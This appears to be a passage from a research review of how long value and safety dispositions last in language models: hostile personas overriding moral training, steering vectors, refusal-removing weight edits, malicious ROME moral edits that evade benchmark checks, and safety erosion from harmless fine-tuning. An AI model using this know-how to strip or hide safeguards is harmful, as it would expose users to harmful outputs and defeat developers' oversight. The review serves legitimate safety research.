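| Training | Score without persona | Average rise under the five personas | Score as a named fictional character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
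| Random reward, no personas | 0.058 | 0.177 | 0.285 |
| Random reward, with personas | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Reward for moral moves, with personas | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Reward for moral reasoning, with personas | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

Training on moral reasoning cut the average damage from 0.175 to 0.030. The random-reward controls barely improved, so exposure to hostile personas during training was not enough. But these controls don't prove that the moral content mattered, because the judge may have rewarded careful writing or reasoning like its own. Singh acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control in which a judge scores something unrelated to morality.

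The result for moral moves is harder to explain. The damage fell to 0.045, even though the reward for them applied to only 10 of 3,040 sampled responses because the model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds. Singh suggests that a few consistent rewards can push training in a useful direction. The random rewards were much more frequent, so they are a poor control for this condition.

A preservation ratio would be meaningless here, because the trained and untrained models differ by only about 0.015 without a persona. The training hardly changed the model's default behaviour and mostly made it harder to override. The ethical behaviour that weakens in the untrained model under a persona had already been instilled by its developer. The experiment therefore tests how well training reinforces an existing disposition, and a newly instilled value might hold up less well.

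The training that made the models more robust also made them worse at recognising whether an action was wrong. Their accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, fell from 78% to about 67%. The gain in robustness also depends on the model. In a smaller test of 30 dilemmas, without personas in training, Gemma 2 9B resisted four of the five attacks after moral training, but under the fictional persona it scored 0.264 and 0.288, no better than the untrained model's 0.246. On Llama 3.1 8B, the differences were within the margin of error.

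Instructions worked much less well than training. When Singh put an ethical directive ahead of the fictional persona, the score on Gemma 2 27B fell by between 1% and 14%, but on the two smaller models it usually rose.

### A steering vector taken from the trained model

Singh also tested whether an edit could replace the training. The experiment compared the model trained on moral reasoning with the base model on 1,025 prompts containing a hostile persona. At layer 21 of 46, it took the average activation of each model at the last token and subtracted one from the other:

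d = mean(h_trained) − mean(h_base)

Scaling d to length 1 gives a steering vector. Adding 2,000 times this vector to the base model's activations at layer 21, at every token position, cut the average damage from 0.173 to 0.054. The full training cut it to 0.030, so the vector achieved (0.173 − 0.054)/(0.173 − 0.030), or about 83%, of the same reduction. It also lowered accuracy less than the full training did, with the ETHICS score falling by only 3.5 points.

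Singh reports a recovery of about 94% when the fictional persona is left out and only 29% for fiction, but the two figures are not comparable. The 29% is the fall in the base model's score, from 0.280 to 0.198, whereas the 94% is meant as a share of what training achieved. Training only brought the fiction score down to 0.167. After subtracting each model's score without a persona, the vector recovered (0.220 − 0.139)/(0.220 − 0.122), or about 83%, of training's gain on fiction. The same calculation for the other four attacks gives about 84%. The vector does worst on fiction, a weakness it shares with the training it imitates.

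This is some of the most direct evidence that an edit can reproduce a disposition built by training, but Singh tested the vector on the same persona prompts it came from, so its success on unfamiliar attacks is unknown. Singh also chose the layer and strength after looking at the data, although the same method gave little or no benefit at four other layers. The vector needs a trained model to copy from and, like hidden-state editing, acts throughout the answer.

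Steering at 16,000 times the vector was so strong that the model no longer produced a readable choice, with or without a persona. This is the only reason the measured damage from hostile personas fell to exactly zero.

Singh also switched off 160 attention heads, one at a time, while the trained model played the fictional character. For 25 heads, this made the model's choices noticeably worse, and for 38 it made them better. If some heads support the moral training while others support the role, a single direction cannot strengthen one group and suppress the other. The threshold for a noticeable change was 0.02 on 30 dilemmas, so some of these effects may be due to chance.

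### What a fictional frame tests

The trained models resisted a generic fictional role almost completely, with scores near 0.05, but scored between 0.15 and 0.20 as two named schemers from a television series. Models trained without any personas show the same gap, at 0.045 to 0.059 for the generic role and 0.125 to 0.175 for the named ones, so it does not seem to arise because the training included generic fiction but not the named characters. The models probably learned in pretraining how a famous character behaves in detail, so they rely less on their own defaults when playing one.

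Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the value is meant to apply only to the assistant or also to the characters it plays. If honesty applies only to the assistant, it can play an innkeeper who overcharges guests and still quote its user the right price for a real room. If honesty also applies to its characters, every innkeeper it plays has to be honest.

The dilemmas can't separate these two cases, because each dilemma is a short story and the model's choice has no effect outside it. The distinction matters less for the agents Singh is concerned with, whose persona may come from a retrieved document or another program's output, since a payment goes through whether the assistant or its character decided to send it. A better test would give the model the same character in two settings, one where it narrates a choice and one where it uses a tool to carry the choice out. If the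 model's own values still guide it while it plays a character, it should behave differently when it uses the tool.

Models' ordinary dispositions influence the characters they play. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue 40 stories from partway through. At each of 3,846 decisions, it also ran the model without the character's personality and goals, giving it only the facts and the story so far. In about three quarters of the decisions analysed, the model's default action was one that the persona allowed. When the default and the persona differed, the default was usually more cautious.

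Caution often did not stop the characters from crossing a line. When a persona called for doing so by means such as force, theft or deception, the characters did it about 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the models without the persona. The 66% may overstate the default rate, because the model was still reading a story in which the character had already behaved that way. Zhang and colleagues did not edit or fine-tune the models, and they leave open whether fine-tuning would change how far a character will go.

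Playing a role may also leave the model's view of the world unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle. Prompting and supervised fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on their internal representation of truth. Character training shifted that representation somewhat, most clearly in the larger model. These results are consistent with a value applying to the model itself and not to the character it plays, although the experiment tested factual beliefs rather than values.

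#### Whether a trait follows the model into another persona

A trained trait could instead be tied to one kind of character and disappear when the model plays another. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning Kimi K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of them, a helpful character has an odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a contrasting character, such as a dismissive one, talks about crows instead. The experiment also swaps the habits, in case one is easier to learn.

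In ordinary conversation, the fine-tuned assistant took on the helpful character's habit of talking about bees about 50% of the time, compared with 10% for the dismissive character's habit of talking about crows. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it talked about crows more than bees. A sarcastic persona likewise took on the sarcastic character's habit. The effect was weaker for personas resembling a saboteur or an inquisitive peer, where the prompt mostly suppressed the helpful character's habit. A base model, with no assistant training, showed largely the same pattern when example dialogues set the persona.

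So the model had learned both habits, and the persona determined which one appeared. If character traits work the same way, training an assistant to be honest through examples of a polite, helpful speaker might leave its rude personas unaffected. But honesty is very different from a habit of mentioning bees, and the stories taught the other persona a competing response. A trait might carry over more easily to personas that haven't been taught a competing response.

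*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) offers some support for that. In training, each model was told that it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, and it acquired beliefs such as being worthless or incapable. The researchers then measured the beliefs again with a standard assistant prompt and with no system prompt. The trained belief remained above chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting, at 44% to 88% of its original shift. Models trained to believe they were incapable also answered "I don't know" more often on unrelated tasks. These results show that a trait can spread beyond the role in which the model learned it, but neither setting tested whether it would survive a role written to exclude it, such as a character who believed the opposite.

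## Behaviour edits written into the weights, after later fine-tuning

Nearly all the tests of edited and trained character so far have worked through the prompt. Glass and colleagues instead write a behaviour into a language model's weights, train the model further on general-purpose data, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They know of no earlier study that does this for steering embedded in the weights. They test two edits, one that makes a model answer more briefly and one that makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

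### Writing brevity into the weights

The brevity edit starts from a set of 408 prompts that invite long answers, such as "Explain the stock market." Glass and colleagues ran each model on prompts from this set with and without the instruction "Give a very brief summary response, without preamble." At each layer, they subtracted the average activations without the instruction from the average with it, then scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction d, along which the activations move when a user asks for brevity.

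The edit strengthens whatever part of an activation already lies along d. If h is the output of one of the model's matrices, dᵀh measures how far h extends along d. The edit should turn h into

h′ = h + a·d(dᵀh)

where a sets the strength. With a = 0.5, an output that extends 4 units along d would extend 6 units instead, and the rest of it would stay the same.

The model needs no extra code to do this while it runs, because h is itself a matrix W multiplied by an input z. Substituting Wz for h gives

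h′ = Wz + a·d(dᵀWz) = (W + a·ddᵀW)z

so a developer can replace W with

W′ = W + a(ddᵀW)

and get the same result on every input. No change to W could add a fixed vector to h, because that vector would still be there if z were zero, when any matrix gives an output of zero.

Embedded steering's update, a(ddᵀW), is a product of two vectors, like ROME's. ROME changes what a matrix returns for one key, while embedded steering changes how strongly the matrix's output points in one direction, whatever the prompt is about, so it suits a disposition better than a fact.

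The strength varies from layer to layer. For each model, Glass and colleagues used an automated search to try 200 settings, aiming for short answers and little change in the model's predictions on 100 ordinary prompts. Among the settings that shortened answers by more than 35%, they chose the one that changed those predictions least.

The test of the brevity edit uses 300 prompts from the same set, all ending with a request for a very brief summary, so the scores only measure how short answers are when the user asks for a short one. The edit may have much less effect without that request, since it can only amplify what is already there. A developer who wants a model that is concise by default would have to test the edit without the request.

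### Two kinds of further training

For supervised fine-tuning, Glass and colleagues trained each edited model on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, updating every weight. They estimate that about 0.1% of the examples are refusals, which would be roughly 260. They expected few examples to directly counteract brevity.

The RLHF training used prompts from hh-rlhf, a dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. The reward model gives harmful responses low scores, so this training also works against the refusal edit, but less directly than training on OpenOrca, which supplies refusals for the model to copy. In RLHF, a model learns only from its own responses, and one that refuses 1% of harmful requests will rarely produce a refusal to reward.

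Glass and colleagues warn against reading the results as a comparison of SFT with RLHF. The data differed, and RLHF also used a tenth of the learning rate and ran for about 420 steps instead of 1,024.

### How much of each edit remained

The table gives the preservation ratio for each edit after each kind of training.

| Model | Refusal edit, SFT | Refusal edit, RLHF | Brevity edit, SFT | Brevity edit, RLHF |
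|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 96% of the harmful requests before the edit, 1% after it and 51% after SFT. Its preservation ratio is

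(0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47

so a little under half of the edit's effect remained. After RLHF, the same edited model still refused only 1%.

Both edits survived RLHF almost unchanged but were weaker on average after SFT. For brevity, the results after SFT varied so much that the mean of 0.73 represents none of the five models. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, and two of them became even briefer. SOLAR lost all of it. Its answers averaged 126.5 tokens before the edit, 72.1 after it and 128.2 after SFT.

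Qwen's low ratio for brevity overstates the loss because its answers were already short. The edit cut them by only 13.7 tokens, from 30.8 to 17.1, and SFT added back fewer than ten. The loss is still larger than the choice of test prompts would explain, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.20 to 0.36.

Qwen and SOLAR also lost more of the refusal edit than the other models did. This might be because Glass and colleagues used a different version of that edit in these two models than in the Llama models. But all five models received the same kind of brevity edit, and the same two lost it. This suggests that models respond differently to SFT, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

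To measure variation between training runs, Glass and colleagues repeated one condition, RLHF on Qwen after the refusal edit, five times. Refusal rates ranged from 13% to 16%. The narrow range is reassuring about RLHF, but the edit was stable in that condition anyway. They appear to have run each SFT condition only once, so it is unknown whether a second run would produce the same result for SOLAR.

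### Comparison with unedited models

Glass and colleagues also trained unedited copies of the five models as controls, but only for two of the four combinations of edit and training. They used these controls to check that the training alone did not account for their findings. They did not use them to adjust the preservation ratios, but readers can do so from the published scores.

SOLAR's refusal edit changes most. SFT raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited SOLAR reached 62%. The adjusted ratio is

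(0.62 − 0.79) / (0.04 − 0.60) = 0.30

so the raw figure of −0.04 wrongly suggests that nothing remained. The edited model refused about as often as the original SOLAR had, but clearly less often than the original would have after the same training.

For brevity after RLHF, the adjustment goes the other way. RLHF shortened the unedited models' answers too, from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average, and the edited models ended at 59.4. From the averages, the adjusted ratio is

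(95.9 − 59.4) / (107.8 − 60.7) = 0.77

compared with a raw ratio of 1.03. These are the adjusted ratios for each model, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Refusal edit after SFT, adjusted | Brevity edit after RLHF, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.30 | 0.68 |
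| Mean of the five ratios | 0.38 | 0.86 |

The mean for brevity is 0.86 here rather than 0.77 because each model counts equally, whereas models with long answers dominate the figure calculated from average lengths. Both figures may overstate the loss, because the edit has fewer tokens left to remove when RLHF has already shortened the answers. In proportional terms, the edit cut the average length by 44% before RLHF, and the edited models' answers were 38% shorter than the controls' afterwards.

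Glass and colleagues published no control for the refusal edit after RLHF or for the brevity edit after SFT. The missing refusal control probably matters little, because four of the five unedited models already refused at least 96% of the harmful requests and RLHF discourages complying with them.

The missing brevity control matters more. SFT shortened the edited Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 85.1 to 70.2 tokens, so training on OpenOrca may itself make that model briefer. If the same training would have cut an unedited copy's answers from 169.8 tokens to 100, the ratio would fall from 1.18 to (100 − 70.2)/84.7, or about 0.35. But if SFT lengthens an unedited SOLAR's answers, some of SOLAR's brevity edit survived after all. The mean brevity ratio of 0.73 is therefore the least certain of the four means.

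### Whether opposing data explains the losses

Glass and colleagues argue that an edit fades to the extent that the training data works against it. OpenOrca contains refusals but few examples that oppose brevity, and the refusal edit faded more than the brevity edit. The unedited SOLAR provides some further support, since its refusal rate rose by 19 percentage points after SFT, so the small share of refusals in OpenOrca may have had a real effect. Glass and colleagues describe refusal rates in the unedited models as nearly unchanged by SFT, but this is true only of the other four models, whose rates had almost no room to rise.

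SOLAR is also the main problem for this explanation, because fine-tuning removed its entire brevity edit even though the data supposedly did little to oppose brevity. OpenOrca may oppose brevity more than Glass and colleagues assumed, since a dataset can teach long explanations without containing requests for them.

The two edits differ in more than the amount of opposing data. Developers had trained all five models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal may be unusually easy to relearn. The difference between SFT and RLHF could simply be because the RLHF run changed the models less. In the runs with the refusal edit, SFT changed the weights along the edited direction by 2.1% of their original size, compared with 0.7% for RLHF.

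Glass and colleagues did not vary the amount of opposing data, and they say a controlled study would need to do so. An experimenter could fine-tune the same edited model on versions of OpenOrca containing 0%, 0.1% and 1% refusals. If the edit faded as much without refusals as with them, opposing data could not be the main cause. If the edit lasted without them, a developer could protect it by removing the few hundred refusals from a quarter of a million examples.

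The results also cover only full fine-tuning, which Glass and colleagues chose as the worst case for an edit. But LoRA removed more of MEMIT's factual edits to GPT-J than full fine-tuning did. Most people who adapt an open model use LoRA or a similar method, so this is a large gap in the evidence.

### The behaviour returns but the edit stays

The obvious explanation for a lost edit is that training reversed it. Glass and colleagues checked this with the vector recovery ratio:

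ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖)

W_orig is a matrix before the edit, W_steer is the same matrix after it, and W_ft is the matrix after further training. ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly the matrix can push its output along d. Suppose it is 10 in the original model, the brevity edit raises it to 15, and fine-tuning lowers it to 14.9. Then ρ = (14.9 − 15)/(10 − 15) = 0.02, so fine-tuning has undone 2% of the edit's change. A ratio of 1 would mean that fine-tuning had returned ‖dᵀW‖ to its original value.

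Across all 20 runs, the ratio averaged 0.4% and never exceeded 1.9%. The refusal edit lost 69% of its effect on behaviour after SFT, but its ratio averaged about 1%. Models that recovered more of their old behaviour did not reliably recover more of their old weights (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

Because ρ compares only strengths, it could miss some kinds of change. Glass and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the edit the later training cancelled, number by number. If E is the edit (the weights after it minus the weights before it) and U is the change that fine-tuning made, the reversal fraction is

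rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It equals 1 if training subtracts the edit exactly, and 0 if the two changes are unrelated. The average was 0.09% and the highest value was 0.79%. That maximum came from SOLAR's refusal edit after SFT, the run in which the old behaviour returned most completely, but more than 99% of the edit was still in place.

These small percentages are not very surprising, because fine-tuning changed the weights along d by an average of only 1.2% of their original size. Even if all of that change had worked against the edit, it could have undone only a small part of a strong one. The measurements therefore rule out a reversal of the edit, but training this light could hardly have caused one. It is more surprising that such small changes can bring a behaviour back. This is probably because fine-tuning adjusts every layer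 at once, and many small adjustments that favour the same behaviour add up.

Fine-tuning changed the weights more than twice as much along the edited direction, d, as along a random direction. But the change was nearly at right angles to the original pattern of weights along d, with an average cosine of 0.071 in the six runs that allow the comparison. Cheng and colleagues found something similar for edited facts, where fine-tuning moved the activations nearly at right angles to the edit.

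Glass and colleagues infer that the behaviour comes back through other pathways, because it returned while the edit stayed in place. They have not traced those pathways. The abstract of an earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, states that fine-tuning develops "alternate pathways", but the EMNLP 2026 paper leaves open whether the model reuses existing circuits or builds new ones. The paper's measurements exclude the matrices that produce attention's queries, keys and values, where some of the relevant change may be.

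With the brevity edit, fine-tuning might lengthen answers without creating a new pathway, by strengthening some other tendency, such as giving examples. The amplified brevity signal would still shorten answers, but the other tendency would outweigh it.

An experimenter could distinguish these cases by recomputing the brevity direction in the fine-tuned SOLAR. If the new direction nearly matched d, and amplifying it still shortened the answers, the original mechanism would still control length and training would only have counteracted it. If amplifying d no longer had much effect, something else in the model would now control length. Glass and colleagues suspect that d no longer controls the recovered behaviour, but they did not reapply the steering to test this.

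A developer therefore can't confirm that an edit still works by finding it in the weights, and has to measure the behaviour again after each round of training. Glass and colleagues prefer to steer the model while it runs where possible, because the developer can recompute the steering direction after fine-tuning. That doesn't help a developer who releases the weights and can't control how others run the model.

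### Debiasing and safety edits in image models

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on image generation in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*. They edited text-to-image models and then fine-tuned them, mostly on 1,220 anime-style images. One edit reduces gender stereotypes about professions, so that a prompt for a CEO no longer produces a man nearly every time. This is closer to editing a disposition than changing a single fact would be, although it concerns only professions.

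The paper concludes that edits generally fail to persist, but its figures for debiasing show a milder loss. It measures damage as the absolute difference between the edited model's score before and after fine-tuning, so a change in either direction counts as damage. The meaning of the score is also unclear. The paper defines it as the distance from an even gender split, so that 0 is perfect balance, yet the edited model scores between 0.50 and 0.63 on all six professions, which looks more like the share of one gender.

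Whether 0 or 0.5 means balance can reverse the interpretation of a result. The largest reported change is for teachers after LoRA, from 0.53 to 0.24. Fine-tuning made the pictures of teachers much more balanced if 0 means balance, but replaced an even split with a strong bias if 0.5 does.

He and colleagues published scores for unedited models with the same fine-tuning, so an adjusted preservation ratio is possible under either reading. These ratios are calculated from their scores and cover the six professions together. The DreamBooth method teaches a model one new object from a few pictures.

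| Fine-tuning | Ratio if 0 means balance | Ratio if 0.5 means balance |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| DoRA | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| LoRA | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| DreamBooth | 0.82 | 0.77 |

By either reading, roughly half or more of the debiasing remained. He et al. recommend LoRA rather than full fine-tuning or DoRA for preserving edits, but their measure of damage averages 0.115 for all three. With 30 images per profession, small differences between the methods mean little.

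They also used 50 prompts and human judges to test an edit meant to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing violence, nudity and other unsafe content. The number of unsafe images fell from 10 to 2 after the edit and rose to 8 after full fine-tuning. An unedited model with the same fine-tuning also produced 8, so by this count nothing remained of the edit. The edit survived completely if judged by the number of safe images, which was 39 for the edited model and 29 for the unedited one.

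The two counts disagree because a separate safety filter blacks out some images before anyone can judge them. After full fine-tuning, it blocked 10 of the unedited model's images and none of the edited model's. Another image model, FLUX, had no blocked images, so its results are easier to interpret. The edit reduced FLUX's unsafe images from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning raised the count to 7, compared with 9 for the unedited control. The adjusted ratio is (9 − 7)/(11 − 3) = 0.25, although it depends on a difference of two images.

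Edits to particular objects and people, such as who appears as the Prince of Wales, lasted better than the debiasing. But He and colleagues made these edits with ReFACT, which changes the part of the model that reads the text, and used another method, UCE, for the debiasing and safety edits. They recommend UCE as the more durable method, even though their comparison of tasks seems to favour ReFACT's edits. The study therefore doesn't settle whether the difference comes more from the method or from facts being more durable than dispositions.

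The safety result bears on the argument about opposing data, because FLUX lost most of the edit even though the anime pictures were not chosen to undo it. But the pictures come from a series about fighting ninjas and may well contain some violence, so the data may not have been neutral.

<!-- placeholder removed -->

### Personality and values edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND

Searches of preprints found no study that fine-tunes a language model after changing its personality or values with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, although one may exist elsewhere. Facts edited with these methods often fade during later training, but nobody seems to have checked whether edited traits do too. Results from existing studies of personality or value edits still give some idea of what a durability test would have to deal with.

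*CounterMoral* edits moral judgements, for example changing what cheating on an exam illustrates from dishonesty to creativity. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new judgement almost every time in the original wording, but its average score fell to 0.27 on reworded actions. ROME takes its key from the words that describe the action, and the reworded prompt no longer contains them. LoRA training on the same judgements scored 0.86 on reworded actions. If someone fine-tuned the ROME-edited model, testing it with the original wording would show whether a memorised answer had survived. Testing it with reworded actions would reveal more about its values, but the edit had little effect on those prompts even before fine-tuning.

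*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* uses "sustained" to describe moral shifts that carry over from the edited scenario to others. It involves no further training, so it doesn't show whether the shifts survive later fine-tuning. The edits barely affected general ability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3 8B scored 62.2% before editing and 61.8% after malicious ROME edits. A company that downloaded such a model might notice nothing wrong, and nobody has tested whether the company's own fine-tuning would remove the edit.

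MEND's personality edits to Llama 2 had no clear effect to begin with, so fine-tuning would have nothing to erase.

The most promising candidate is the method in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, which attaches a trait to the word "I". These edits may be fragile, because fine-tuning changes a matrix mainly along the keys in its training text. An assistant often uses "I", so conversational data would keep changing the same matrix along keys close to the edited one. Conversations that already fit the edited personality might reinforce it instead.

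In the same study, ordinary supervised training of Qwen2.5 1.5B on at least 10,000 examples raised the share of replies that express Thinking to 0.610, compared with 0.620 for the 12 edits. Because the trained and edited models express the trait almost equally often, they could be used for a fair test of whether an edited personality fades faster than a trained one. The test would involve fine-tuning both models, along with an unedited copy, on the same unrelated data.

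## Traits instilled by ordinary training, after further training

Nobody seems to have run that comparison for personality. The closest evidence is about refusing harmful requests, a trait that developers instil in most released assistants through ordinary training. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) found that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning can weaken this trait considerably.

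Researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models on either Alpaca, a set of general instructions with example responses, or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Neither task rewarded harmful answers. They then gave the models 500 harmful prompts and used a judge model to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct initially gave unsafe answers 2.8% of the time. After 100 training steps with two examples each, the rate averaged 25.5% for Alpaca and 13.8% for maths. With LoRA, the rate rose only to 12.1% for Alpaca and did not measurably rise for maths, where it was 2.3%.

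Calculating a preservation ratio would require the unsafe rate of a similar model without safety training, which Poppi and Lukas don't report. If that rate were 60%, the ratio after fine-tuning on Alpaca would be (60 − 25.5)/(60 − 2.8), or about 0.60.

Trained refusal looked much more durable in Glass and colleagues' controls. Four of their five unedited models refused about as often after fine-tuning on OpenOrca as before, so in that study the trained disposition outlasted the refusal edit. The results may differ because OpenOrca contains a few refusals, or because Poppi and Lukas measured only the first 100 steps and some of the early damage may be temporary. Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers 31.1% of the time after 20 steps on Alpaca and 10.6% after 100.

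### The reversion direction

Poppi and Lukas suspect that training on harmless data moves a model partly back towards an earlier state in which it would help with anything. They had no model in that state to measure, because a base model is not yet a chatbot. They made a substitute by training the base model for 50 steps on ordinary conversations with refusals filtered out, and they call the result a *helpful-only* model.

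The reversion direction is the difference between two averages:

v = μ_H − μ_S

μ_H is the helpful-only model's average activation on 128 harmful prompts, at the last token and in one late layer. μ_S is the safety-trained model's average on the same prompts. To measure how much of a model's later movement follows v, Poppi and Lukas saved the model after 1, 20 and 100 steps and calculated

A = (net distance moved along v) / (total distance travelled between saved versions)

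If the activations travel 100 units in total and end up 30 units further along v, A is 0.30.

The researchers settled the details of this test after four pilot runs, then trained five more models, some on a version of Alpaca with answers in a structured data format. Across the new runs, A was 0.295. Only 5% of comparison directions, which were built from random variation between prompts, exceeded 0.068. The choice of substitute made little difference, since nine helpful-only models trained on three datasets gave directions with an average cosine of 0.86.

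This movement is less clearly a return to an earlier state. The helpful-only models learned from helpful answers without refusals, and Alpaca and GSM8K also consist largely of helpful answers. As Poppi and Lukas acknowledge, a model could move towards v because it is learning similar material, whatever state it was in before. A useful control would be to give the same harmless training to a model that had learned to refuse from the start and never had a permissive stage. If that model moved in the same direction, the movement would be ordinary learning.

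They also calculated how a small shift along v would change the first word of an answer to a harmful prompt. In Llama, "Okay" gained most, and the top ten also included "Sure" and "Here", along with neutral openings such as "What" and "Well". The shift therefore seems mainly to make the model less likely to open with a refusal, which is a much narrower change than losing a value such as concern about harm.

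### Correlation and intervention

Poppi and Lukas took 12 saved versions from four Llama runs and compared the direction in which each had moved with its rate of unsafe answers. Versions that had moved more directly along the reversion direction gave unsafe answers more often, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958 (1 means that the two rankings are identical). The 12 versions are not independent, because each run supplied three. Versions saved after one step were also low on both measures, but the correlation is still 0.88 without them, so training time alone doesn't explain the relationship.

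To test whether the movement causes the loss of safety, they changed the training objective. In one condition, they added a penalty for moving along v:

loss = task loss + λ · max(0, p)²

Here p is the distance moved along v and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another condition rewarded the model for moving in the direction of v. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after 100 steps on Alpaca, averaged over three runs.

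| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Movement opposed | Movement reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.2 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 24.6 | 5.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.4 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.8 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 | 17.2 | 9.9 | 33.8 |

The order is the same for all six models. There was plenty of general damage to the models, but it doesn't explain the order. Llama 3.1 8B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 74.9% to 40.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the movement reinforced, it scored about the same, 42.3%, but gave twice as many unsafe answers.

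The results are weaker evidence that this particular direction matters. In a later experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Poppi and Lukas applied the same kind of penalty to five random directions. Four made the model safer, and the five together reduced unsafe answers by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction. With one random penalty, only 1.3% of the model's answers were unsafe, although it had moved somewhat towards the helpful-only state. The reversion penalty left 16.9% of answers unsafe, even though the model had moved slightly away from that state.

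The added objectives change safety, but safety can't depend only on distance along v. Poppi and Lukas accept that v is not the only useful direction, but stress that they chose it before seeing the outcomes, whereas nobody could have known in advance which random directions would help.

#### Safety rehearsal

A developer can also preserve a model's refusals by training it on its own safe answers alongside the new task. Poppi and Lukas used 64 such answers and gave their loss a quarter of the weight of the task loss. This *safety rehearsal* reduced movement along the reversion direction by 30.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30.3% in Qwen2.5 7B, even though the method doesn't use that direction.

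Rehearsal had a larger effect on behaviour, reducing unsafe answers from 20.7% to 0.4% for Llama and from 18.5% to 1.9% for Qwen. But the rehearsal prompts came from the same dataset as the test prompts, which may exaggerate the improvement. On HarmBench, a separate test with a stricter judge, rehearsal prevented about 92% of the rise in unsafe answers for Llama and 43% for Qwen.

In principle, a developer could preserve a personality the same way, by mixing a few dozen of the model's own in-character answers into the fine-tuning data. But refusals have a fairly standard form, so 64 examples might cover them better than they would cover a personality.

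### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a more general reason to expect trained dispositions to fade. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so they treat training as the compression of several datasets at once. The pretraining data are vastly larger than the data used for alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. They derive that when further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Up to a constant factor,

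|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

where D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the alignment data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses of fit. If D₁ were a million times larger, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen about a million times faster. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less, and call the tendency *elasticity*.

The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data. It also assumes that the model is trained on all the datasets together, so it does not account for the order in which the model learned them.

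In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first but less safe after the unsafe training. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews. The initial decline was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

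The main result is hard to reconcile with the formula. A larger alignment dataset should act like a stiffer spring and lose less of its effect, but the models trained on more safe answers lost more. Ji and colleagues explain that these models had moved further from their pretrained state and therefore returned faster, but that explanation depends on distance, not on the size of the dataset. The loss could also occur without any return to the pretrained state, because unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly.

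Harmless data provide a better test of whether fine-tuning returns a model to its pretrained state. When Poppi and Lukas fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on Alpaca, its activations moved more towards those of the helpful-only model (a cosine of about 0.77 after 100 steps) than towards those of the base model (about 0.56). This fits a drift towards permissive assistance better than a return to the base model.

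Ji and colleagues also saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training on the earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as resistance to alignment. However, the gap was only 0.0002 in one comparison, and the earlier answers may have been easier to predict.

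*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the damage from further training to examples whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted. These examples produce the largest gradients. If this is right, a developer could protect a disposition by leaving out a small part of the new data, even when none of that data is harmful.

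### Realignment after narrow fine-tuning

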